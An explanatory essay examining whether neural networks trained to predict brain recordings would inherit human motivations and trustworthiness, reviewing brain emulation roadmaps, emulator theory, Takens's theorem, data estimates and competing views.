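# Would models trained on brain activity inherit human motivations and trustworthiness?

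## Brain emulation, recording-trained models and the promise of human values

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. No one has built one of a person or any animal. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, describe the basic idea as scanning one brain's structure in detail and writing software so faithful to it that the software behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

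AI safety researchers became interested in modelling the brain because engineers have no dependable method for giving an artificial mind good values. A mind's values are the things it pursues or avoids for their own sake, in new situations as well as familiar ones. The researchers reasoned that a computer model that copied a person closely enough ought to have human values too, without anyone having to write them down.

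That argument concerns emulations built from a brain's structure. A newer, cheaper proposal is to record a brain's activity and train a neural network to predict the recordings. People often call the result an emulation too, which makes it easy to assume that it would also have human values.

### Bostrom's three reasons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the safety case for brain emulation in *Superintelligence* (2014). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, condenses the case into three reasons. First, people have long experience of other people, so they should be able to reason about an emulation much as they reason about one another, and it should be able to reason about them. Second, an emulation derives from a human, so it should have similar motivations and values. Third, emulation should bring a slower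 take-off. Mineault and colleagues explain that brute-force scanning needs huge investments in hardware, so the rest of the world could see it coming and prepare.

The book's claim about take-off is about how fast events would move after the first emulations arrive, and it does not depend on their arriving late. Katja Grace gives two possible reasons for a slower take-off in *Superintelligence 27*, her notes for a reading group on the chapter. Emulations might use computers less efficiently, leaving less spare hardware to fuel a sudden jump, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much better thinkers.

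Bostrom had reservations about each of these. Someone could modify an emulation, and experience with ordinary people is a poor guide to how a modified one would behave. Designers could also build an AI to be easy to understand from the start. A slower take-off might leave more time to work on control, but it would also make many competing powers more likely to emerge together, which he thought was bad. He also pointed out that humans are often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template for an AI's values.

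He also worried that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit a person's values than to do paid work. If so, an emulation could be good enough to deploy before it is good enough to want what the person wanted. This concern bears directly on the cheaper proposal of training models on brain recordings. He also feared that emulation research would spill over into "neuromorphic" AI, meaning systems that borrow from the brain without copying any particular person. A neural network fitted to brain recordings may turn out to be such a system.

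Mineault and colleagues grant that it is easy to find flaws in all three reasons, and note that human motives include aggression and power-seeking. They reply that emulation need only be safer than the other routes to general AI. That is a fair standard, but it assumes that what gets built is an emulation.

### Building from structure, building from recordings

To build a structural emulation, researchers slice a preserved brain into ultra-thin sections, image each one finely enough to show the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), and use software to trace every neuron through the stack. This gives them a wiring diagram, or connectome. To simulate the brain, they represent each neuron with a mathematical model and set its parameters, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing.

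Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how far brain emulation has got with the fruit fly. In 2024 a group at UC Berkeley published a model that used the full wiring diagram of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. When the researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let activity spread through the network, its firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and it reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. They had to silence most of the virtual brain to get these results, and the model does not fly, learn or court. The largest piece of human brain tissue mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre.

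Sandberg and Bostrom expect brain emulation to need little understanding of the brain as a whole. Given a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes state, the large-scale behaviour should emerge even if no one knows why. This makes it plausible that a structural emulation would inherit a person's values. If the scan captures the machinery that produces the person's motives, and the neuron models are right, the copy will contain that machinery even if no one has identified it.

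A recording-trained model involves no such inventory. Engineers take a general-purpose neural network, usually of the same family as the ones behind chatbots, and adjust its parameters until it predicts recorded brain activity, often together with behaviour. In words, the objective is to predict the next moment's activity from past activity, what the subject was sensing and what the subject was doing, and to make the error as small as possible. As a formula:

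L(θ) = Σₜ ‖ x(t+1) − f( x(t−k), …, x(t), s(t), b(t); θ ) ‖²

Here x(t) is the recorded activity at time step t, s(t) the stimulus, b(t) the behaviour, k how far back the network's input goes, f the network and θ its parameters. Training adjusts θ to lower L, the total squared error. (For counts of nerve impulses, researchers usually replace the squared error with a measure better suited to counts.) After training, researchers can feed each prediction back in as the next input, so that the network generates activity as a language model writes text, by repeatedly predicting the next word.

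Predicting brain activity does not by itself produce behaviour, so Mineault and colleagues describe a fuller design called an embodied digital twin. The network predicts behaviour as well as activity and controls a simulated body in a simulated environment, where engineers train it further on tasks that the recordings cover poorly. Mineault and colleagues aptly compare this to the way companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot. This is some reason to doubt that the twin would inherit human values, because the rewards in that last stage would come from the engineers and not from the brain.

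Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation matters for comparing the routes. They use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches its internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. According to a footnote in their roadmap, a system that gives the same outputs as another from the same inputs, within a tolerance, emulates it only if the rule that carries one internal state to the next is also the same, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

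L contains no term for that rule. A low score means the predictions are close, but it does not establish how the network arrives at them. But because the recordings come from inside the brain, they constrain the network more tightly than a record of speech and movement would, though how much more is one of the main points of dispute.

### From the roadmap to "lo-fi" emulation

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It gives scientific, economic, personal (back-up copies of oneself) and philosophical reasons for pursuing emulation. Safer AI is not among them, and the workshop deliberately set ethics aside. Most participants thought an emulation would have to model the brain at least down to individual spiking neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them, so the plan did not rely on prediction from recordings alone.

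By 2018 deep learning had made it possible to imagine a middle path between copying a whole brain and learning everything from scratch. In *WBE and DRL* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen, crediting the Reddit commentator starspawn0, described a kind of imitation learning. Researchers would show many people the same images, record their brain activity, and train one network to match each person's activity in turn. The aim is to learn the general algorithm that every brain runs slightly differently, not to copy any particular person. Branwen's brief remarks on AI risk make no promise about values. They say that a network imitating the human brain might well reach general intelligence long before emulation does, and that this possibility deserves more thought.

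A few years later, people began to hope that this method could also make AI safer. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that backs early-stage technology, brought some thirty researchers to Oxfordshire for its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Many of them had come to expect general AI much sooner than before, so emulation would have to be developed quickly to arrive first. The organisers described emulation as a way to make software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". One working group proposed "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", in which researchers would film and record the sound of a mouse's entire life, fit a neural network to the data, and scan the animal's connectome at the end to check the network.

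A year later, around sixty participants at a workshop in Berkeley compared four official pathways, one of which was "lo-fi" emulation (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). Its supporters expected it to produce a human-like, aligned general AI, even if general AI was only a few years off. Catalin Mitelut of New York University proposed a "neural emulator" that would apply language-model methods to recordings of rodents to predict both their behaviour and their neural states, and asked whether this could bypass the slow process of explaining how brains work. Participants also listed weaknesses of the lo-fi approach, including a lack of data and the difficulty of covering all the situations that matter. The group working on structural emulation thought its own approach was safer than lo-fi emulation.

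Bostrom hoped emulation would bring a gradual transition, and Mineault and colleagues tie that hope to a costly, visible, brute-force effort. Lo-fi emulation appeals to people because it might avoid that effort, but the speed that makes it attractive also weakens this part of Bostrom's case. Schons took up brain emulation mainly to limit the risks of advanced AI, but now reports being less certain that giving machines human thought would align them, given how fast AI is moving.

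### What the recordings contain

"Brain activity" covers several different signals, and a network can learn only from the one it is trained on. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ways of recording them, none of which captures every neuron in any animal.

| Recording | What it measures | Reach and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes | The electrical pulses of single neurons, through electrodes in the tissue | Millisecond timing, but usually no more than about a thousand neurons at once |
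| Calcium imaging | Light from an engineered protein that glows when a neuron is active | Up to about a million neurons in a small patch; a few to thirty images a second, slower than neurons fire; mostly animals |
| Intracranial EEG | Voltage at electrodes inside the skull, pooled over the many neurons near each one | Fast, and available from people, but only where surgeons have placed electrodes |
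| EEG | Voltage on the scalp, summed over large areas of the brain's surface | Millisecond timing, very blurred location |
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | The whole brain, but indirectly and with a lag of seconds |

Schons calculates that a full recording of a human brain would take about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods today read a million cells about twenty times a second, or about 20 million measurements a second.

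Mineault and colleagues found around 100,000 hours of neural recordings of all kinds publicly available in 2024. The single-neuron data, all from animals, came to roughly 3.3 million neuron-hours (a hundred neurons recorded for one hour count as a hundred neuron-hours). In one large archive, ten datasets held more than 94% of the neuron-hours, nearly all of them from mice and zebrafish. Measured in hours, the most plentiful data were intracranial EEG from people with epilepsy, whom hospitals often monitor continuously for a week.

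The detailed data come from mice and fish, while each number in the human data combines the activity of thousands of neurons or more. This makes it harder to learn human values from either. The amount of data is also a problem. In a talk at the 2024 workshop, Patrick Mineault equated a million hours of neural data with a trillion words or word-pieces of text, and thought that might be near the right amount for training. The open archives held about a tenth of that. Several groups have also found that each equal improvement in prediction requires multiplying the amount of data, as with language models.

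### The models of 2026

The best-known model of this kind is a "digital twin" of part of the mouse brain, which Andreas Tolias's group at Stanford published in 2025. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* explains that the group recorded the visual cortex of mice watching action films and trained a network on the recordings. The network could then predict how the neurons would respond to films that were new to the mice. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) lists the network's five parts, called perspective, modulation, encoder, recurrent and readout. Together they predict neural firing from what the mouse sees and its bodily state, but none of them chooses an action.

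Other models forecast brain activity without being tied to one sense. *CalM* (2026) presents a model that takes calcium imaging from the start of an experimental trial and predicts the activity of the whole recorded population for the rest of the trial. Similar models exist for spikes, fMRI, EEG and intracranial EEG.

*BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test so far. It uses over 600 hours of single-neuron recordings from 139 mice, covering 276 brain regions, made while the animals turned a small wheel to move an image on a screen. Models could learn from 126 of the mice and were tested on the other 13. The tests were reading behaviour from activity, predicting hidden or future activity, and identifying which region a neuron belonged to. Training on many animals worked better than training on a single session, but no method did well on all three kinds of task,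 and gains depended heavily on how closely the training objective resembled the test. This weakens the hope that a network trained to predict activity will also pick up everything else about an animal, although the mice were all doing one narrow task and larger models may do better.

Few of these systems attempt what the safety argument needs. According to *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026), most large models in the field are built to decode behaviour from brain activity or help with diagnosis, not to generate an animal's natural behaviour. Dan Yamins, a Stanford researcher who hopes to see a model of the whole human brain, told Weiler that it "won't have a personality or anything like that". He wants it for predicting how brains respond to diagnostic tests and designing better treatments for depression, and thinks a model of an individual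 person is well out of reach for now. The model the safety proposals envisage, trained on recordings from humans, is therefore still hypothetical.

### Prediction, values and trust

The claim that software will be aligned because it comes from human brains conflates three questions, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

*Does it predict a human?* Training optimises for this, but there is more than one way to judge it. Sandberg and Bostrom note that as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until even a perfectly good model diverges from the real brain. They suggest a less strict test, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to meteorology. A model might forecast neural "weather" for a short while and get the "climate" right for much longer, meaning that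 its behaviour stays typical of the creature it models. One proposed check is an embodied Turing test, in which judges try to tell a virtual animal from a real one across many environments, including unfamiliar ones.

A network might predict what a person will do, and even what their neurons will do, without having anything that functions like the person's desires, just as a good poker player can predict a greedy opponent's next bet without being greedy. Inheritance here means that a model has human values because it reproduces the process that produces them in the brain, while mimicry means that a different internal process yields the same outputs or brain signals. The two look alike in situations similar to the training data, but they would behave differently in situations far from it, or after the model had continued learning. Branwen's method, which pools many brains, would at best give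 a model the values of a typical human, not those of someone chosen for good character.

Trustworthiness means reliably acting well towards others when unobserved, powerful or in unfamiliar conditions. Many people with ordinary human values fail to do this. Mineault and colleagues note that humans make war and favour their own family and faction, and that even identical twins can lead very different lives. An emulation that ran faster than any person, or in thousands of copies, would have a kind of power under which human character has never been tested.

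There are four views on these questions. According to emulator theory, a good enough predictor of a brain is a copy of it, values included. A more modest view is that brain data can make an AI system see and judge more like a human without copying anyone. Sceptics reply that a model trained on recordings is a predictor unlike a human mind, which learns to imitate a human without having human motives. Others think the argument over copying misses the danger, because even a faithful copy of a decent person would be unsafe once it had the speed, number of copies and power of an emulation.

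## The view that a good enough predictor of a brain is a copy of it

Some researchers think that a network that predicts a brain well enough is a copy of it. If the model moves from state to state as the person does in every situation, then whatever makes the person want things must also be at work in the model. On this view, imitating a person and inheriting their motivations differ only in degree, and a nearly perfect predictor has the same mind as the person.

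### Prediction within a bound

The formal version of this idea goes back to a footnote in the 2008 roadmap, which Mineault and colleagues restate for brain and body together. Write x(t) for the state of a brain and body at time t, and x̂(t) for the model's prediction of it. The simulation succeeds if, given the state at a starting time T₀, it predicts the state at all later times within a bound ε, a margin of error that researchers fix in advance:

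‖ x̂(t) − x(t) ‖ < ε for all t > T₀

Chaos rules out exact prediction of a brain over long periods, so in practice the limit on prediction error has to be the looser one Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, which is the size of the brain's own noise.

How strict the standard is depends on what x includes. Mineault and colleagues include the activity of the neurons, the position and speed of the limbs, the load on each muscle, and the levels of neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond and learn. They also include the connectome, because it holds the animal's memories. A model that met the bound on all of this would have to predict how a person learns, since learning changes the connectome. Researchers disagree about how much of the body belongs in x. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives arguments for a detailed body, because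 hormones and metabolites constantly alter the brain's state, and for a generic one that only lets the brain sense and act on its environment.

An emulation must also share the brain's rule for moving from one state to the next. A model that correctly predicts the next state from every possible starting state, under every possible input, meets this requirement, because two rules that agree in every case are mathematically the same rule. At the chosen level of description, simulating the brain this accurately is the same as emulating it.

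A model trained on brain recordings falls short of this ideal because engineers can record only part of x, and their recordings cover only the states the person happened to pass through.

### How a history can stand in for the full state

A partial recording can reveal quantities it didn't measure if it covers a period of time. A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows where the weight is but not which way it is moving. Two photographs taken a moment apart show both. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this in 1981.

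Suppose it takes d numbers to specify the state x of a system, and an instrument reads off just one number, h(x). Let φ be the rule that carries the system forward by a fixed interval τ. Now put m successive readings in a list:

Φ(x) = [ h(x), h(φ(x)), h(φ(φ(x))), … ]

If m is at least 2d + 1, then for a typical instrument no two states of the system give the same list, and the mapping between states and lists is smooth in both directions. As *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) explains, the reconstruction also preserves features of the system's motion, such as how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart.

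This is the basis of the best argument for the inheritance view. A network that predicted the next reading perfectly from such a list of past readings could drop the oldest reading, add its own prediction and repeat. The list would then move through its possible values exactly as the system moves through its states, up to a one-to-one relabelling, which is the condition Sandberg and Bostrom set for an emulation. Nobody would need to put an electrode near the cells that signal hunger, provided that hunger affects the activity the electrodes record.

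Takens's proof, however, holds only under certain conditions. *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) lists the main ones: the readings must be free of error, and the system must be deterministic, behave regularly around its points of rest, and have no cycle whose length matches the sampling interval or one of its first m multiples. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) adds that the recording must be long and densely sampled, and that the instrument must not introduce a symmetry that the system lacks. An instrument that reads only the pendulum's height breaks this last condition, because the height is the same at matching points on the left and right, so no history of heights can show which side the pendulum is on. Outside influences on the system are allowed, which matters because a brain constantly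 receives stimuli.

Brains are noisy, and so are the instruments that record them. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues report that mathematicians have extended the theorem to systems with a limited set of random disturbances, using longer lists of measurements, but that these extensions fail for random systems in general. Their own version applies to probability distributions over states, and they use it to reconstruct wind patterns from partial data. The original theorem applies however slightly a part of the brain affects the recorded signal, but when the effect is slight, noise makes that part's state impossible to recover in practice.

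The history would not have to be very long. Mineault and colleagues estimated that researchers can reliably detect about 30 independent patterns of activity in the roundworm *C. elegans* and hundreds in larval zebrafish, and extrapolated to between 10,000 and a million in the mouse. If we use the mouse figures as a rough stand-in for d, the history needs between about 20,000 and 2 million readings. A single channel sampled 1,000 times a second would supply them in 20 seconds to 33 minutes.

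But those figures count patterns of activity under a few laboratory conditions and leave out the strengths of synapses, which change with experience and help determine what a person will want next year. Including them would make d vastly larger. A brain that keeps learning also never returns to quite the same state, so even a lifelong recording would capture most regions of its state space at most once.

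Small networks do use past inputs in the way Takens's result suggests. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) simulated the Lorenz system, three linked equations with chaotic solutions. They trained simple networks to predict the next value of one of the system's three variables, using only noisy observations of that variable. As training went on, the two variables the networks had not seen became easier to decode from their internal activity. Networks that encoded those variables better also tended to predict better, with a correlation of 0.76 for the most flexible decoder.

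Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, found the same behaviour in single-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, as long as the network had enough history and enough internal dimensions. They also caution that training a transformer to predict does not directly require its internal activity to preserve the system's lasting structure. So training on prediction does push networks to track things they never observe, at least in systems far simpler than a brain. Experiments are needed to find out whether it also does so with human data.

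### Mitelut's emulator theory

Catalin Mitelut, who proposed the rodent "neural emulator" at the Berkeley workshop, has given the most developed statement of the inheritance view. *A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) uses the term for models trained on recordings to predict neural activity and behaviour together.

He begins with the way neuroscientists usually frame their work. They look for three functions. One, Q, gives the next state of the neurons from their present state and the stimulus. The others, F_b and F_c, give the animal's behaviour and its conscious state from the state of the neurons:

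x(t) = Q( x(t−1), s(t−1) )
behaviour = F_b( x(t) )
conscious state = F_c( x(t) )

Mitelut thinks this framing involves three assumptions: that someone can eventually write these functions down, that they describe mechanisms without which the behaviour or experience could not occur, and that finding them takes data from single neurons or something finer. Emulator theory drops all three. In place of x he puts w, the activity of whatever parcels of brain tissue the instrument happens to record. Large datasets then train one network, R, to predict the next w, and two more, E_b and E_c, to turn w into behaviour and conscious states:

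w(t) = R( w(t−1), s(t−1) )
behaviour = E_b( w(t) )
conscious state = E_c( w(t) )

The labels for conscious states are whatever the subject can report. None of the three networks has to resemble a circuit in the brain.

Mitelut calls the size of the parcels granularity, which ranges from the spikes of single neurons (fine) to fMRI (coarse). He expects accuracy to rise with finer recordings and more data, and supposes that matching behaviour and having conscious states would each require some threshold granularity. He doubts that today's fMRI would be enough, but sees no theoretical barrier to building an emulator from enough fMRI data.

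That last claim goes too far. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that a modeller can ignore the small parts of a system only if it has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom because a laser has scale separation, but turbulent fluid lacks it. The brain may fall somewhere in between, and they cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. They consider it fairly unlikely that modellers could stop at the level of small columns of cortex, and an fMRI measurement is usually coarser than that. If a coarse signal averages away something that affects later activity, recording the same signal for longer recovers it only where its later effects rise above the noise.

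The theory's central claim, which Mitelut calls the path-independent neural causality conjecture, is that behaviours and conscious states depend on which neural activity occurs and not on what caused it. He asks the reader to imagine two neurons that receive signals from the senses. An experimenter records their spikes, cuts the incoming connections, and uses electrodes to make the neurons fire in the same pattern. Everything downstream goes on as before, and Mitelut argues that the subject could not tell the difference. He then extends the thought experiment to individual synapses, networks that feed back on themselves, and finally a whole brain.

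He also puts the argument as a causal diagram. Earlier neural states P₁ and P₂ cause the states S₁ and S₂, which are together enough to produce a conscious state C. Once S₁ and S₂ are in place, P₁ and P₂ make no further difference:

C ⊥ (P₁, P₂) | (S₁, S₂)

C is independent of the P's given the S's, so anything that brings about S₁ and S₂ will bring about C. Mitelut thinks a computer running an emulator could do this.

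He adds that noise and chaos would make even two copies of the same brain diverge, so no one can fix in advance how accurate a predictor must be to count as the real thing. Researchers will have to settle on empirical tests. In the talk *Lo-fi approaches for uploading*, Mitelut proposed a Turing test for agency based on an animal's natural behaviour. Such a test would detect a bad copy but could not distinguish a good copy from a good mimic.

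### Urges evoked by electrodes

Mitelut's theory concerns behaviour and consciousness. It applies to human values only if desires are neural states that can be reproduced in the same way as any others. He offers some evidence that comes close to desire. Surgeons can evoke emotions, visual images and speech by passing current into the brains of awake patients, and in a well-known 1991 study stimulation produced an urge to act. In mice, researchers have used light to activate neurons in the visual system, producing behaviour that reflects a perception, and have improved the animals' apparent mood by reactivating the cells involved in a positive memory.

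These experiments show that an outside cause can start a feeling. But in every case the current or light enters a living brain that is otherwise intact, and the brain's own circuits produce the feeling once triggered. Mitelut grants that the stimulation very likely engages specific circuits rather than random ones. The experiments don't show whether a predictor without those circuits would feel an urge, because no one has removed the circuits.

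The causal diagram has the same gap. It shows that the P's can be replaced while S₁ and S₂ remain states of real neurons. A model trained on recordings has no neurons, only numbers that represent their activity. To close this gap, Mitelut relies on what he calls an ideal emulator, a model built from unlimited data at unlimited resolution, which would contain every component of the brain that matters. Most people who accept structural emulation would accept that an ideal emulator has the person's mind, but that does not imply that a model trained on recordings from 32 electrodes has part of it.

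Path independence also helps less with values than with feelings. A feeling is a state someone is in at a particular moment, whereas valuing something is a standing tendency to do things like feed one's children when they are hungry or tell the truth when a lie would be to one's advantage, including in situations that have not come up yet. That tendency consists largely in how earlier states lead to later ones, which is what the arrows from P to S represent, and those arrows are dispensable under the conjecture.

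A defender of emulator theory can reply that R learns those arrows too, since it predicts each state from the last. That is fair, but then the values are only as good as R's predictions in situations outside the recordings. Mitelut appeals here to the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network, and it applies only to a bounded range of inputs.

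### Counting the data

Mitelut argues that modest experiments could supply enough data. He counts each sample from each recorded parcel as one token, the unit in which engineers measure text for language models. One rodent with 32 channels, sampled 1,000 times a second for 30 days, gives

32 × 1,000 × 86,400 × 30 ≈ 83 billion tokens,

and 15 rodents with 128 channels each, recorded without a break for two years, give

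15 × 128 × 1,000 × 86,400 × 730 ≈ 121 trillion.

He rounds these to the order of 100 billion and 100 trillion, and compares the second with his estimate of GPT-4's training data, which is also on the order of 100 trillion.

The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is misleading. The experiment he proposes would record local field potentials, the pooled voltage near each electrode, which change slowly compared with the sampling rate. Two samples taken a thousandth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the second adds almost no information. If the signal contained no frequencies above 100 cycles a second, just over 200 samples a second would capture it completely, and the other 800 would be redundant.

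In the simple case where each sample has a correlation ρ with the one before it, n samples estimate an average about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, a thousand samples are equivalent to about five independent ones, and 83 billion tokens to roughly 420 million. Predicting a brain is a different task from estimating an average, so these figures only illustrate how fast the effective number of samples can fall. Neighbouring electrodes also pick up much of the same activity, and laboratory rodents spend much of their time asleep or repeating the same behaviour.

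Patrick Mineault's rule of thumb from the Berkeley workshop leads to a similar reduction. It holds that a million hours of neural data might be worth a trillion words. Fifteen rodents over two years come to about 263,000 hours, which by this rule would be worth about a quarter of a trillion words, less than 1/400 of Mitelut's count.

In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) from Tolias's group at Stanford trained a model on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The microscopes took 6 to 14 images a second, which the researchers interpolated to 30 a second for training. They had more than 150 billion samples, counting only the original ones. The model's predictions kept improving with more data, but making the model larger stopped helping beyond a moderate size. The researchers conclude that the limit is the amount of data, even for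 one relatively simple system in the mouse. They also suggest that much larger datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as happened with language models. That would support the inheritance view, but it has not yet been shown.

Mitelut is now trying to collect such data. His profile on PL Network, an online directory, lists him as founder and chief executive of Netholabs, a company that records neural activity and behaviour from living animals to train very large models. The company pitches the models on efficiency, robotics and "personalized intelligence", which are reasons to build them whether or not they inherit anyone's values.

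### Learning from inside the teacher

Another argument for inheritance comes from machine learning. The online post *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* ("ems" is short for "emulations") ranks three ways of acquiring intelligence from hardest to easiest. The hardest is learning from scratch by trial and error, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. The next is imitating what humans produce, as language models do. The easiest is distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network on both the answers and the internal activity of a "teacher" network.

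Distillation works because a teacher network's internals carry more information than its final answer. Suppose the teacher labels a photograph "husky". A student network trained only on that label learns one fact. If it is also trained on the 25% probability the teacher gave to "wolf", it learns something about how huskies and wolves resemble each other. If it is trained on the activity in the teacher's middle layers, it has a target for each stage of the computation.

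The post applies this to people. It argues that language models already produce human-like thinking with a very unhuman design, even though they learn only from what people write down. A network trained on electrode recordings would learn from what goes on inside people's heads, which should make it much more like them. Engineers would train the models on "kind non-psychopaths", and the models would be aligned because they are "basically copies".

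A brain is a poor teacher for distillation. The post says distillation requires perfect information about at least parts of the teacher, and the ability to run calculations on its internal states and connection strengths. Engineers can also give an artificial teacher any input as often as they like. From a person, they get a small, noisy sample of brain activity, no connection strengths, and only as many examples as the person has time to experience. The post acknowledges that no instrument reads every neuron and that some important regions lie deep beneath others, but its proposal relies on a partial view still being far better than none. It sensibly suggests testing this by giving a student model only a noisy, compressed view of an artificial teacher's internal activity and measuring how much it learns.

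Mineault and colleagues report a similar experiment. They trained student image classifiers to match a teacher network's internal representations, then measured the students' robustness to images altered to fool them. The students could become more robust when the measurements of the teacher's activity were clean, but the benefit disappeared when the measurements were noisy enough. This is encouraging in one respect, since the students picked up a general trait from the teacher's internal activity. But brain recordings are noisy, and a trait like kindness is probably harder to find in them than robustness to altered images. Mineault and colleagues suggest fitting a model to the recordings first and using its cleaner activity to teach the student, which would help only with traits that the fitted model had already captured.

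The other difficulty is that a good mimic would also behave like the person it came from, so matching behaviour doesn't show that a model is a copy. According to the post, models that behave like the people they came from will be aligned because they are basically copies. But the post's list of worries includes a damaged copy losing its empathy or sanity, and recordings failing to capture memory and learning, which change over time. Each of these failures could leave everyday behaviour looking normal for a while.

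### Where the other views part company

The argument for inheritance holds only if the recordings contain enough information about the person, training makes the model work the way the person does, and the resulting copy is safe to have. Critics reject different conditions.

The more modest view is that brain recordings rule out many of the networks that could produce intelligent behaviour but leave a great many others. Mineault and colleagues describe the value of brain data in roughly these terms, and say that even this premise needs careful examination.

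Sceptics who see the model as a foreign predictor argue that a system can predict a motive's effects without having the motive. They can accept everything Ostrow and colleagues found. A network that forecasts a hungry person's behaviour may well have an internal variable that tracks hunger, but these sceptics regard that variable as an estimate of someone else's hunger. Defenders of inheritance reply that once the model runs on its own predictions and controls a body, the variable makes it look for food, and they ask what more hunger could be. Many sceptics also deny that the recordings contain enough information, because most come from the brain's outer layers and the basic drives depend heavily on structures deep beneath them.

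People who think even a faithful copy would be dangerous can accept the whole argument that it would inherit human motivations, including the parts about Takens's theorem and kind volunteers. They deny only that a kind person's values would keep the copy safe once it ran faster than a human brain and existed in large numbers.

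## The view that brain data makes a model more human-like without copying anyone

Mineault and colleagues, and Gwern Branwen before them, expect less of brain recordings than Mitelut does. They want recordings to make an AI system perceive, judge and act more like a human, whether or not it copies any particular person. "We don't have to import brains wholesale," Patrick Mineault told neuroscientists in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*.

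Mineault and colleagues want to avoid copying a person because a faithful copy would have human vices along with human virtues, and even choosing an admirable person to copy (their example is Gandhi) raises hard questions about identity and values. They would rather reproduce selected traits, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. But Mineault admits in the essay that researchers understand many of the relevant traits poorly, including how people balance competing rewards and simulate other minds. Those two traits are much closer to values than robust vision is. Training on recordings might get round this lack of understanding, because the data could carry a trait that no one can yet describe.

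The Foresight Institute has moved towards similarly cautious wording. The organisers of its 2023 workshop hoped for software that would be aligned simply because it came from human brains. In its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), the institute described whole brain emulations as "interpretable and alignable" and listed lo-fi emulation alongside them. Under its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, whose grantees include Mitelut, it sought lo-fi emulations "without full structural fidelity". In *AI-first science*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, the institute invites projects that would prove the lo-fi route works and says emulation could be "easier to align with our values", which means someone would still have to align it.

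### Narrowing the set of possible minds

Mineault and colleagues consider all possible systems that behave intelligently, of which only a small proportion would be safe for people. Ordinary training finds a system that gets the right answers, but many unsafe systems would get them too. Each extra requirement rules out some candidates, and the hope is that most of those left are safe.

Proponents of this view suggest several requirements that might make a model more human-like without copying any particular person. The model could have to match recorded brain activity as well as behaviour. A network trained only to copy behaviour can learn a shortcut that works on the training examples and fails elsewhere, and shortcuts are harder to find if the network must also match the steps in between. The model could also have a body and have to act in a world. Engineers could optionally constrain its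 wiring, using a connectome or compact rules like those in the genome, which is far too small to list every connection. They could also use causal data from experiments in which researchers stimulate neurons and measure what follows, as some have begun to do in the roundworm *C. elegans*. A network fitted only to passive recordings can wrongly model a neuron that fires alongside a movement as causing it.

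Mineault and colleagues leave open whether this hope is justified, but Bayes' rule shows what a demand has to do to make a system safer. If "fits" means that a system meets the demand, then

P(safe | fits) / P(unsafe | fits) = [ P(safe) / P(unsafe) ] × [ P(fits | safe) / P(fits | unsafe) ]

Narrowing the set of candidate systems helps only if safe systems are more likely than unsafe ones to meet the requirement. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a hundred is safe. A requirement that eliminates 99% of the safe systems and 99% of the unsafe ones makes the set a hundred times smaller, but still only one in a hundred is safe. A requirement that keeps half of the safe systems and 5% of the unsafe ones raises the safe share to about nine in a hundred.

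Most of the benefits researchers have found so far concern competence. Mineault and colleagues cite work in which more varied data, or consistency with a connectome, made models generalise more robustly. More robust generalisation would help safe and unsafe systems about equally. The last ratio in the formula could even be less than one, because people compete for status and hold grudges, and a system with those tendencies might match human brain recordings better than one without them.

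The best reply is that engineers can choose recordings that bear on values. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people while they play complex games that involve cooperation and ethical choices. They also think brain data could be especially useful for states that behaviour may conceal, such as intent, malice and sycophancy. Donoso (2026) makes a more general argument in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so a person's observable actions are a projection of their brain activity. Donoso hypothesizes that brain scans, which approximate this activity, contain useful information that actions lack.

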